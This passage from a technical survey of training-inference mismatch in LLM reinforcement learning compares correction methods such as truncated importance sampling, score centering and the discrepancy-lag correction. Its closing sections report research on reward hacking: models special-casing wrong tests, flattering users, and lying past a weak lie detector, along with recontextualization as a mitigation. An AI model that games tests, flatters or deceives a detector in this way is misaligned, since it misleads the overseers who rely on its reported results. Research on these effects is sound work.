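Li and Liu put the bias of token weights at $O(T^2\Delta_{\max})$, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest divergence at any token, and the bias of exact sequence weights at zero. Li, Liu and colleagues derive a similar bound for the error in the improvement that the token-weighted objective predicts. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two programs' next-token distributions differ by at most $d$ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) after every possible prefix. By position $t$, the distributions of prefixes differ by at most $(t-1)d$. At each position, the predicted gain can change by at most $2d$. Combining these and adding up the positions gives

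$$|\mathrm{error}|\le 4d^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)=2T(T-1)d^2.$$

For 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, the bound is 1,677, which is useless when no reward exceeds 1. Li, Liu and colleagues derive tighter bounds that grow more slowly with length, and the best gives 4.1 in this example if some other divergences are also small. They describe this as the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses, but an error bound of 4.1 is still almost useless to a developer because a change in average reward can't exceed 1 either.

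Their method, Trust Region Masking, drops a response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a limit. They argue that dropping individual tokens can't restore a guarantee, because it changes the loss but not how far apart the two policies are. They acknowledge that dropping responses can't restore one either, because the guarantee applies only if every possible prefix satisfies the limit, in which case there is nothing to drop. They also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require this condition but subtracts the share of rejected responses from the predicted improvement. They recommend using the method to remove the noisiest gradients and as a diagnostic, with a warning if fewer than 70% of responses pass.

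In the experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, training stayed stable when responses with a maximum divergence above 0.05 or an average above 0.001 were rejected. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed separately but worked together, because the limit on the maximum catches isolated outliers and the limit on the average catches small errors that accumulate. The maximum that worked is 500 times the value in the numerical example, so the theory doesn't explain why training was stable. A limit on the maximum also rejects long responses more often, because they have more tokens that could exceed it.

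*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a compromise that drops individual tokens but lowers the divergence limit for later ones once earlier tokens have used up a shared budget. Early tokens use more of the budget because their divergence is weighted more heavily.

### Subtracting the drift

*Score centering*, from Marek and Ryabinin, removes the drift without any ratios. It replaces the score $s$ of the sampled token with

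$$\tilde s=s-\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score under the engine's probabilities. The centred score therefore averages to zero, so a constant reward produces no update on average. In the two-token example, $\bar s$ is 0.1 on A's logit. The scores of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.4 and −0.6, and their average is $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$. If only A earns a reward of 1, the average gradient is $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, which is the covariance part of the update.

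The main advantage over importance weights is that the correction depends only on the prefix, so a rare token with a huge ratio can't increase $\bar s$. A separate reward baseline for each prefix would also work, but the trainer would have to learn the baseline, whereas it can calculate $\bar s$ directly.

The calculation requires the engine's probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Qwen3 has about 152,000 entries, and Marek and Ryabinin estimate that storing all of them for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take 20 terabytes. (Trust Region Masking's exact divergence needs the same data, although Li, Liu and colleagues describe it as free of extra inference cost.) Marek and Ryabinin store only the engine's 128 most likely tokens, a set $H$, and assume that the rest of its distribution has the same shape as the trainer's:

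$$\bar s\approx\sum_{v\in H}(q_v-m\,p_v)\,s_v,\qquad m=\frac{1-Q_H}{1-P_H}.$$

Here $Q_H$ and $P_H$ are the total probabilities that the engine and the trainer give to the tokens in $H$, so the factor $m$ rescales the trainer's remaining probability to match the engine's. The formula needs no sum over the remaining tokens because the trainer's scores average to zero over the whole vocabulary. Training with 128 tokens, or even 32, worked as well as using the full distribution, and the running time with 128 was within 1% of that of the other methods.

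Centering can also remove the drift that returns when the token weights are capped. The trainer subtracts the average weighted score, $\sum_v q_v w_v s_v$, where $w_v$ is the weight on token $v$. Exact weights already make this average zero, so centering has no effect when the weights are exact.

Some bias remains even after exact centering, because the engine still determines the prefixes and the continuations. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{train}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{infer}})$ at each prefix, which discourages the trained policy from moving far from the policy that generated the data. Combined with truncated importance weights, the method scored highest on all six of the paper's agent tasks. It was developed mainly for data generated with outdated model weights, so those results are weak evidence of how well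 it handles numerical mismatch alone.

### Measuring the disagreement in log-odds

A fixed limit on $k$ treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues separate confidence from disagreement by using the *log-odds displacement*,

$$e=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Rearranging this gives $\frac{1-q}{q}=\frac{1-p}{p}\exp(e)$. Adding 1 to both sides turns the left-hand side into $1/q$, and multiplying by $p$ then gives

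$$k=\frac pq=p+(1-p)\exp(e).$$

Suppose $e=1$. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.99, then $k=0.99+0.01\times2.718\approx1.02$. If it gives a token a probability of 0.1, then $k=0.1+0.9\times2.718\approx2.55$. The mismatch in log-odds is the same for both tokens, but a cap of 2 on $k$ truncates only the second. The cap would affect the first only if $\exp(e)$ exceeded 101.

Because the spread of $e$ depends little on confidence, a displacement of a given size is about equally unusual for any token. *Calibrated importance sampling* therefore caps $\exp(e)$ at $1+\lambda$, which is the same as using the weight

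$$w=\min\{k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\}.$$

With the default of $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 1.023 at $p=0.99$ and 3.07 at $p=0.1$. Both of the tokens above keep their full weights. If $e$ were 2 instead, their ratios would be 1.06 and 6.75, and the method would truncate both. The method caps only large ratios because ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in a trained mixture-of-experts model.

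Yu, Zhao and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the resulting gradient by

$$b^2\left(\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)(\exp(e)-1-\lambda)_+\big]\right)^2+\frac{b^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[w^2].$$

The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The first term comes from the weight that the cap removes, and more data does not reduce it. The second is a variance term, which shrinks as the number of tokens $n$ grows. The bound assumes that no token's gradient is longer than $b$ and that tokens contribute independently. Independence is unrealistic within a response, so the paper suggests replacing $n$ with a smaller effective number of tokens. The bound also measures error relative to the token-weighted gradient, so it leaves out the bias from uncorrected prefixes.

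Any finite cap has a similar bound, so the reason to prefer this one is where it puts the bias. At 6,000 positions, its bias was 0.0064, compared with 0.0078 for a fixed cap of 2, and it removed less weight from uncertain tokens. When $p$ is almost 1, the cap becomes narrower than the rounding of the stored log-probabilities, so the method sets a floor of 0.005 on $1-p$. Without this floor, average accuracy in one experiment fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

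### How the methods compare

Marek and Ryabinin tested the methods under deliberately severe mismatch by adding random noise to the weights of the engine's copy of Qwen3-0.6B. At the highest noise level, only runs with score centering stayed stable. Truncated importance sampling collapsed after about 40 steps at that level and after about 180 steps at the middle level.

They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics. With the engine's attention cache in 4-bit floating-point numbers, centering reached 52% training accuracy and truncation 51%, while masking collapsed late in the run. With the engine in 8-bit integers and its cache in 4-bit integers, centering reached 30%, truncation 12% and every other method under 5%. They ran centering and truncation with three to five random seeds in these settings, but most of the weaker methods with only one. Centering therefore has a clear advantage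 when the mismatch is extreme, but little or none when it is milder.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues compared ten approaches under ordinary mismatch. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three seeds each, then averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. KPop masks tokens based on a KL divergence computed from the probabilities that the generation and training programs assign to the sampled token, and GSPO clips the length-normalised probability ratio of the whole response.

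| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated token weights | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| KPop | 33.5% | 36.2% | 69.1% |
| Sequence truncation | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Sequence rejection | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
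| FP16 in both programs | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Calibrated importance sampling came first on all three models, but its lead over the next method was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and its own results varied between seeds by about as much. Its lead also depended on the choice of $\lambda$. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the other positive values tested gave scores between 32.5% and 34.1%, all slightly below IcePop's. The evidence that correction helps at all is stronger, although correction made a difference of more than two points only on Qwen1.5-MoE.

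In one of their ablations, keeping the upper cap but also raising very small weights towards 1 reduced accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE to 6.0%, far below the untrained model's 28.9%. They conclude that a correction should leave small weights alone. But the uncorrected run gives every token a weight of 1, which is never closer to the exact ratio than the ablation's weight, and it scored 31.0%. Errors in individual weights therefore can't by themselves explain the collapse.

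*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* instead compares corrections with the run that had no mismatch. It trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO in four ways, all of which reject responses whose summed divergence exceeds a limit:

- Two of the runs used rejection alone. One measured the divergence with the mismatch ratio and the other with PPO's ratio between the current trainer and the engine. The mismatch ratio gave higher rewards, presumably because PPO's ratio also includes the intended movement of the policy.
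- The other two added truncated token weights to rejection by the mismatch ratio, one with the $K_1$ estimator and one with $K_3$. Both followed the matched VeXact run most closely, and the choice of estimator made little difference.

The ablation suggests that isolated outliers and accumulated error both matter, which fits with Li, Liu and colleagues' two loose limits working only together. But none of the four runs used truncation without rejection, so we can't tell whether rejection was necessary. The test also covered only one small model and one set of mathematics problems. Because the limit applies to a sum, it would presumably reject too many long responses in other settings.

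### What reweighting cannot repair

None of these corrections changes the engine's arithmetic, so the deployment gap remains. Dropping tokens or responses also loses information that later steps cannot recover. If a rule rejects 30% of responses, the time spent generating them is wasted. Li, Liu and colleagues note that rejected responses tend to carry a disproportionate share of the importance weight, so even a low rejection rate can change the objective substantially. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* argues that without a matched control for comparison, developers have to set the limits for these corrections largely by trial and error.

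All the methods assume that $p$ and $q$ describe the same token after the same context, so they can't repair rollouts in which re-encoding has changed the token IDs or a chat template has changed the context. A rejection rule might discard the worst of these rollouts, but it would also hide the bug.

### Corrections in production models

Truncated importance sampling spread quickly because it needs only one extra number per token. By late August 2025, less than three weeks after publishing the method, Yao and colleagues listed verl, slime, SkyRL and OpenRLHF among the frameworks that had integrated it. The related workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that the method improves ordinary BF16 training and stabilizes training with heavily quantized engines.

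Developers of several large models chose to discard data instead. Ring-1T was trained with IcePop. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect's report on a model trained with sequences of up to 65,536 tokens, calls two-sided token masking critical and warns that an unaddressed mismatch can crash a run after several days. Prime Intellect also dropped every rollout that contained a token with a ratio below 0.00001. Truncation alone would have given that token almost no weight but kept all the tokens after it, even though they follow a context that is nearly impossible under the trainer's probabilities.

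According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek used geometric-mean masking of whole responses to train DeepSeek-V3.2, and Cognition used sequence-level masking to train its code-search model, SWE-grep. DeepSeek went further with DeepSeek-V4 by making the arithmetic of the generation and training programs match bit for bit.

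## Why the mismatch can grow during training

In several experiments, the numerical mismatch grew during training, even though it should stay roughly the same size because most synchronous systems copy the trainer's new weights to the inference engine after each step. Both programs then begin every batch with the same model, and their kernels and number formats don't change during a run. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that the mismatch rose by 88% when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics.

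The software does the same arithmetic throughout training, but its rounding errors depend on the numbers it processes. For example, if training brings two experts' scores closer together, the same rounding error is more likely to change which one the router selects. The size of the mismatch therefore depends on the weights as well as the software, and training can change it by updating the weights. It is less clear why training would increase the mismatch rather than reduce it.

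Training can also get steadily worse while the mismatch stays constant, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the mismatch grew. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.5, the engine gives it 0.6, and every advantage is positive. The score drift pulls the trainer towards 0.6. But the engine is a copy of the trainer, so by the time the trainer reaches 0.6, synchronization has moved the engine to about 0.69. The gap in log-odds is unchanged, and the drift keeps pulling the trainer upwards. Marek and Ryabinin attribute the instability to this kind of feedback loop.

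### An extra term in the objective

Dong and colleagues start from the objective that the trainer in effect maximises. Let $X_t$ be a token's contribution to the GRPO objective and $k_t$ its mismatch ratio, the trainer's probability divided by the engine's at the same weights. Because the engine draws the tokens, each contribution in effect has a weight of $1/k_t$. The average of $1/k_t$ under the trainer's probabilities is 1, so the difference between the actual objective $J'$ and the intended one $J$ is a covariance:

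$$J'-J\approx\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{train}}\left(X_t,\ \frac1{k_t}\right).$$

The formula is approximate, partly because it accounts for the choice of each token but not the prefix before it. In the earlier two-token example with equal rewards, the gradient of this term on A's logit is 0.1, which is the whole error. The covariance here is therefore the bias, unlike the one in the score-drift split, which was the learning signal.

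Dong and colleagues call optimizing this extra term *objective-level hacking*. The term favours tokens that have a higher probability in the engine than in the trainer when the advantage is positive, and disfavours them when the advantage is negative. Dong and colleagues suggest that optimizing it moves the weights into regions where the mismatch is larger.

That last step is a hypothesis and does not follow from the formula. The optimizer treats the engine's probabilities as constants, so it never calculates how a change in the weights would affect the mismatch. In the two-token example, the extra term only moves the trainer's probabilities towards the engine's. For the hypothesis to hold, something else has to connect the direction of the bias with the weights' sensitivity to rounding.

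A theorem in *Every Step Evolves* assumes that the biased part of each update raises the divergence between the generation and training programs roughly in proportion to the divergence's current size. Under this assumption, a large enough divergence grows by at least a constant factor per step. At 1% per step, it would double in about 70 steps. But the assumption is most of what needs explaining, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

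Because of its name, objective-level hacking can also be confused with reward hacking, in which the grader is flawed. For example, a coding model can earn a high reward for bad code by hard-coding the answers to visible tests. Objective-level hacking can occur even with a perfect grader, because the error is in how much each token counts. Reward hacking raises the measured reward, while the runs Dong and colleagues describe end with the model performing worse.

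### Experiments that change the objective

Dong and colleagues measured the mismatch as the standard deviation of $k$ over all tokens in a step. They sampled 16 responses to each of 128 problems with vLLM, then made four updates with Megatron.

They first added truncated importance sampling, which reweights tokens in the loss but doesn't change either program's arithmetic. The mismatch still grew, but much more slowly. *Every Step Evolves* describes a similar pattern for the smaller model Ring-mini-2.0. Without correction, the gap grew rapidly and the reward collapsed after 180–200 steps, while truncation and IcePop kept training stable for 600 steps. Both comparisons are good evidence that the objective affects the mismatch's growth. They can't show exactly how, because a correction that keeps training stable might also keep the mismatch small for other reasons.

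Dong and colleagues set GRPO's upper clipping limit to 1.20, 1.24 or 1.28, and the mismatch unexpectedly grew fastest with the tightest limit. Clipping removes selected tokens from the gradient, so it also changes how much each token counts. At the first measurement, it removed only 0.15–0.24% of tokens. GSPO, which clips whole responses, had a clipping rate of 15% and showed no abnormal growth, so the amount of clipping can't explain the growth across methods. The clipping limit also affects how quickly the policy changes and how varied its output stays, so the GRPO experiment shows a correlation between clipping and growth but doesn't isolate the bias from removing tokens.

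In the most direct test, Dong and colleagues started from GSPO, where the mismatch was stable, and deliberately introduced an error by multiplying the weight of every token with a trainer probability below 0.1 by 3, 2 or 1.2. The mismatch grew in all three runs, and faster with larger factors. It also grew when they gave these tokens no weight at all. It did not grow with random weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, although these changed individual weights by about as much as the factor of 1.2 did.

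These interventions show that systematically misweighting tokens can make the mismatch grow in this model. They don't establish that ordinary growth has the same cause, since rounding doesn't multiply the weight of every unlikely token by a fixed factor. An estimate of the injected term rose along with the mismatch in the run with a factor of 2, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

Some of the measured growth may reflect a change in what the model writes. For a given gap in log-odds, $k$ varies more for uncertain tokens than for confident ones. So if the model becomes less certain, the standard deviation of $k$ will rise even if the programs agree as well as before. Policy entropy surged in the runs with raised weights, so this could explain part of the growth in mismatch there. It can't explain the growth in the ordinary GRPO run, where entropy fell.

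Dong and colleagues also propose a feedback loop to explain why collapses are hard to reverse. The engine rarely samples tokens whose probability it underestimates, so the average $k$ of sampled low-probability tokens is below 1. This average fell further during training, which worsened the misweighting and, they suggest, widened the mismatch again. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent the collapse.

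### Growth without experts or policy lag

Mixture-of-experts models are especially prone to mismatch because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, numerical differences and older weights can both change which experts run. Dong and colleagues also trained a dense model (one without experts), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its mismatch rose by only 2%, compared with 88% for the larger model over the same number of gradient steps. The training data also differed, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

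In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much stronger growth in dense models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with one update per batch, which rules out policy lag. In the smaller model, the mismatch rose along with the gradient norm, and accuracy collapsed around step 300. A learning rate ten times lower kept the mismatch small. Switching to FP16 did not prevent the collapse, unlike in the experiments of Qi and colleagues.

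Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that training had moved the weights into sharply curved regions of the objective, where small numerical errors have larger effects. Their measure of the mismatch sums the log-probability gap over a whole response before taking the absolute value, so longer responses tend to raise it. Average response length grew from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, but the mismatch rose sharply about 200 steps later, so length is unlikely to be the only cause.

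One learning-rate schedule uses the jump in length as a warning. It halves the learning rate at regular intervals until the rate reaches a tenth of its initial value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the time the jump took to appear. The schedule stabilized both models, and it also worked when combined with token masking, which had failed alone. However, the factor of 1.8 comes from only two models.

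According to their analysis, lowering the learning rate reduces the penalty from noise quadratically, but reduces true progress and the direct effect of bias by about the same factor. The success of a lower learning rate therefore fits an explanation based on noise, but it does not establish which part of the gradient caused the problem. In Dong and colleagues' test, however, random weights caused no growth. The two results are compatible if the noise in that test was too small, or if bias first moves the model's weights to a place where noise becomes harmful.

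### Splitting the gap into discrepancy and lag

Li and colleagues reach a different conclusion, that the numerical part of the mismatch hardly changes and that the growing part comes from old weights. They take the logarithm of the earlier exact split into a mismatch ratio and an update ratio. If $p_\theta$ is the trainer's current probability, $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ its probability at the engine's weights, and $q$ the engine's probability, then

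$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag }\ell}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy }e}.$$

With the earlier probabilities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40, the lag is 0.174, the discrepancy is 0.049 and the total is 0.223.

Li and colleagues ran their 40-step Countdown experiment on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, three times for each setting. They tested the 8-bit engine, a BF16 engine that kept its initial weights throughout, and an 8-bit engine that also kept its initial weights. With the 8-bit engine, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token, or about 2% of a token's probability. With the stale BF16 engine, the discrepancy was below 0.001, while the lag grew about a hundredfold. The stale 8-bit engine had the same discrepancy as the 8-bit engine with updated weights.

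Between synchronizations, the discrepancy for a given token and prefix must stay constant because neither the engine nor its weights change. The discrepancy can change when the engine receives new weights, so the finding that it stayed nearly constant in the 8-bit runs is experimental and applies only to those 40 steps.

The best correction depends on the source of the mismatch. The table below gives results for Qwen3-0.6B after 40 steps. *Deviation* is the KL divergence from a model trained on-policy, divided by the divergence between two such models trained independently, so a value near 1 reflects only ordinary variation between runs. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

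| Correction | 8-bit engine: deviation, accuracy | Stale engine: deviation, accuracy | Both: deviation, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7, 26.4% | 345, 0.2% | 107, 0.2% |
| PPO, recomputed denominator | 14.3, 26.2% | 699, 0.0% | not tested |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.74, 43.2% | 4.5, 20.9% | 3.9, 27.1% |
| Score centering | 0.80, 46.5% | 31.7, 12.2% | 28.1, 18.4% |
| Truncation with centering | 1.1, 46.0% | 2.1, 32.0% | 2.6, 30.5% |

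Marek and Ryabinin had seen a similar pattern, except that PPO still worked with stale weights in their experiments. The difference probably comes from the denominator of PPO's ratio. Li and colleagues used probabilities that the trainer computed just before each batch, so the ratio left out the lag from earlier batches and clipping could not limit its effect. Marek and Ryabinin used the probabilities that the engine recorded, so their ratio included that lag.

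### How the policy lag feeds itself

Suppose a stale engine gives a bad token a probability of 0.3, but the trainer has already lowered it to 0.1. The engine still draws the token three times as often as the trainer would, and each draw makes the trainer lower the token's probability again. An importance weight of 0.1/0.3 corrects for the extra draws. Score centering doesn't correct for them, because it removes only the part of the update that depends on the average advantage.

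Each unnecessary push increases the lag, which leads to more unnecessary pushes. Let $\Delta_k$ be the total change in the weights since the last synchronization, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g_k$ the on-policy gradient. For small changes, the bias left after a correction is roughly $-M\Delta_k$, where the matrix $M$ depends on the correction. The next change is then

$$\Delta_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta M)\Delta_k+\eta g_k.$$

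In a direction where $M$ has a negative eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the accumulated change $\Delta$ by $1+\eta|\lambda|$ before adding the new gradient. If that factor is 1.05 and the gradient is constant, the weights move about three times as far in 40 steps as they would without the bias. Synchronization interrupts this feedback by resetting $\Delta$ to zero.

Several measurements support this account. With score centering, the bias grew almost linearly with the size of $\Delta$ and reached 2.5 times the gradient noise by step 40, whereas with importance sampling it stayed within the noise. Tokens with negative advantages also had a larger average lag than tokens with positive ones (−0.66 versus −0.37 at step 20), but only with score centering.

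Li and colleagues then halved the learning rate. If the bias were constant, the extra distance travelled with score centering would grow linearly with the learning rate times the number of steps. The loop adds a quadratic term. Including this term in the fit raised $R^2$ from 0.90 to 0.987. Any additional term improves a fit somewhat, so the better evidence is that the term's coefficient was positive in all six separate fits.

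The linear approximation is much less reliable as a quantitative prediction. By step 20, its best cosine similarity with the measured bias was 0.55, and by step 40 it overestimated the size of the bias by a factor of up to 3,400. Replacing the linearized weights with exact ones reduced the overestimate to less than a factor of eight, but usually lowered the cosine similarity. The evidence that the lag feeds back into training is therefore stronger than the evidence for this formula.

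### When importance weights stop working

Importance weights correct the choice of each token only while they stay reasonably even. If $\rho=p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the part of the ratio that comes from lag, the *effective sample size* as a fraction of the batch is

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}.$$

It is 1 when every weight is 1. If half the tokens had a weight of 0 and the other half a weight of 2, it would be one half, because only half the batch would contribute.

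On Qwen3-1.7B with a stale engine, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11. It would have done so at step 14 if the lag had followed a normal distribution, but a few tokens with very large ratios made it fall sooner. The importance-sampling runs also began to deviate from on-policy training at step 11, and their deviation reached 152 by step 30. This timing makes one half a plausible threshold, but it is not a mathematical limit, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with other values.

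### The discrepancy-lag correction

Their *discrepancy-lag correction* (DLC) treats the two parts separately. It first multiplies each token's score by its lag ratio $\rho$, or by zero if PPO's clip removes the token. If $u_v$ is the result for token $v$, the contribution of a sampled token $y_t$ to the update is

$$A_t\left(u_{y_t}-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}[u_v]\right).$$

The first term corrects for the lag, and the clip limits extreme ratios. The second term subtracts the engine's average of that weighted score, which removes the drift caused by the numerical discrepancy. When the effective sample size falls below one half, the system copies the trainer's weights to the engine.

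DLC did best on Qwen3-1.7B. After 40 steps with a stale engine, its average accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training and 0.5% for importance sampling. Importance sampling with the same synchronization rule averaged only 36.6% because one of its three runs collapsed. DLC needed one synchronization per run, while importance sampling needed two to five.

Without synchronization, two of the three DLC runs ended below the untrained model's accuracy. Their measured deviation still stayed near 1 because Li and colleagues computed it on prefixes written by the initial model. The trainer's own responses, however, had shifted towards tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. A stale engine rarely samples such tokens, so token-level corrections rarely apply to them.

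DLC's advantage over the best simpler method, truncation with centering, is less clear. Truncation with centering did about as well on Qwen3-0.6B (32.0% against DLC's 31.7%) and slightly better in single runs on Qwen3-8B (51.8% against 49.6%). Li and colleagues did not test it on Qwen3-1.7B, where DLC looked strongest. On that model, DLC took 113 seconds per step, compared with 53 for importance sampling, although about 19 of the 113 seconds came from an unnecessary calculation.

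In a more realistic test, the engine received new weights after every step, and tokens could be up to four versions old. In single runs on Qwen3-1.7B, DLC reached 55.9%, importance sampling 52.9% and on-policy training 56.8%. Fresher weights left less lag to correct, and the difference between the methods was much smaller.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The loop that Li and colleagues describe can't explain the growth that Dong and colleagues measured, because they evaluated both programs at the weights that generated the batch. The ratio Dong and colleagues measured therefore contains only the numerical discrepancy, and the disagreement is about whether that discrepancy stays constant.

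| Experiment | Model | Length of training | Measure of the discrepancy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Mixture of experts, 30B | Hundreds of gradient steps | Standard deviation of token ratios | Up 88% |
| Dong and colleagues | Dense, 7B | Same range of gradient steps | Standard deviation of token ratios | Up 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Dense, 4B and 8B | More than 300 steps | Gap in log-probability summed over a response | Sharp rise near step 300 on the 4B model |
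| Li and colleagues | Dense, 0.6B and 1.7B | 40 steps | Gap in log-probability per token | Nearly constant |

These results conflict much less than they appear to. Dong and colleagues also found a nearly constant discrepancy on a dense model, and Zhang and colleagues' dense models were stable for far longer than 40 steps before the mismatch rose. Step counts are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a different optimizer and a much higher learning rate, and their smaller model's accuracy rose from 8% to 46% in those 40 steps. But Li and colleagues deliberately limited most of their measurements to models that had not collapsed, and the other groups saw the largest gaps in collapsed models.

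The measures also differ because a few large errors can raise a standard deviation while barely changing an average over tokens, and because a sum over a response grows with its length. Li and colleagues limited responses to 377 tokens, while the other two groups allowed about 8,000.

It is therefore reasonable to treat the discrepancy as nearly fixed in short, healthy runs with dense models, but there is little reason to do so for long runs or mixture-of-experts models. DLC remeasures the discrepancy at every step, so it could still remove the drift if the discrepancy grew. However, the bias that remains after centering would also grow, and Li and colleagues' experiments do not show how large it would become.

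## What a model learns when the training prompt differs from the generation prompt

The experiments on numerical mismatch measured accuracy, reward and stability, so they provide little evidence on whether a mismatch can teach a model a particular bad habit. Researchers have tested this more directly by deliberately changing the prompt between generation and training. The procedure has three steps:

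1. The model generates a response $y$ under prompt A.
2. A grader scores the response.
3. The trainer replaces prompt A with prompt B, leaves the response's tokens unchanged and computes the loss.

If the trainer accidentally scores the right tokens after the wrong context, the mismatch has the same structure as a deliberate prompt change. With a deliberate change, researchers know exactly what differs and can compare the result with a run in which the prompt stayed the same.

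### What carries over from the first prompt

The older general form is *context distillation*. The model generates responses under prompt A, which contains instructions, and trains on them under prompt B, which doesn't. It learns to behave as if the instructions were still there. Developers have used this method to improve reasoning and to give models a helpful, honest and harmless character. If every response counts equally, the average update pulls the model's behaviour under B towards its behaviour under A. This update has the same form as the score drift with a positive advantage, but with two prompts in place of two programs. If a grader filters the responses, the model imitates only the ones the grader accepts.

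When a model generates responses under prompt A and is trained on them under prompt B, an instruction in A can affect the update only if it changed the responses. Even a change to a passage that the grader ignores can have an effect. Exact importance weights, $\pi(y\mid B)/\pi(y\mid A)$, would cancel this effect by giving less weight to responses that are less likely under B than under A. Context distillation deliberately omits these weights so that the model learns to respond to B as it did to A.

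### Learning to hack from answers without hacks

In August 2025, researchers who later developed recontextualization tested whether a model could learn reward hacking from data that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by *special-casing* the wrong test, meaning returning the answer it expected for that one input. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and 28% of its responses special-cased.

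The researchers sampled ten responses per problem, selected ones without hacks, and used a language-model judge to remove any remaining hacks. They also searched by hand and removed two or three that the judge had missed. The final dataset had only 146 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these examples without the system prompt and another with it.

On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained without the system prompt hacked significantly more often than the original model. The copy trained with the system prompt hacked less often, as expected from training on honest answers. Both copies learned from the same responses, so the change of prompt must account for the difference.

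*Subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait through data whose meaning is unrelated to that trait, happens mainly between copies of the same base model. To test whether it explained the effect, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Training with the prompt removed made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after this training, but every model hacked more than it did when trained with the prompt kept in. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation. The effect also appeared when the model chose between two finished programs, so it didn't depend on the judge's ability to recognise a hack.

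The main objection is that suspicious reasoning remained in the data. The model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In one example, it noticed that a test expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround and then wrote a correct function. The labels were perfect only for the final answers. The researchers agree that the reasoning is the likely cause, but they did not test this by training on the programs alone.

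An invented example shows how training on honest answers can raise the hacking rate. Suppose half of the responses under the hack-encouraging prompt reason about passing the tests, half of those end in a hack, and no other responses do. Removing the hacks leaves a dataset in which a third of the responses contain that reasoning. Under the neutral prompt, suppose only a tenth of responses contain it before training, so the model hacks 5% of the time. If training raises this share to a third but lowers the chance that such reasoning ends in a hack only from 50% to 30%, the hacking rate doubles to 10%. A model that already reasoned this way a third of the time would instead improve, from 17% to 10%. This improvement fits the results for GPT-4.1, and the example suggests that much longer training on the same data might eventually reduce hacking in GPT-4o-mini too.

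One of the published comparisons makes the effect look larger than it is. The model trained on honest answers without the hack-encouraging prompt hacked nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks. But the second model kept that prompt during training, so it could learn to hack mainly when a prompt asked for it. The researchers also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack.

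### Reversing the contrast

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, first released in 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026, reverses the procedure. The model generates responses under a prompt that discourages a misbehaviour, and the trainer computes the loss under a prompt that permits or requests it. The reward stays faulty throughout. The table gives the early results, including a deception task that the conference abstract does not list.

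| Task and model | What the faulty reward favours | Ordinary training | Recontextualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, GPT-4.1-mini | Satisfying a crude measure such as a keyword count | More gaming of the measure | Less gaming than before training |
| Short programs, GPT-4.1-mini | Passing a wrong test | More special-casing | Less special-casing |
| General assistance, Qwen3-8B-Base | Quality plus flattery | More sycophancy | Less sycophancy at similar quality |
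| Emails, Llama-3.1-8B | Lies that a weak lie detector misses | More deception | Less deception and a higher true reward |

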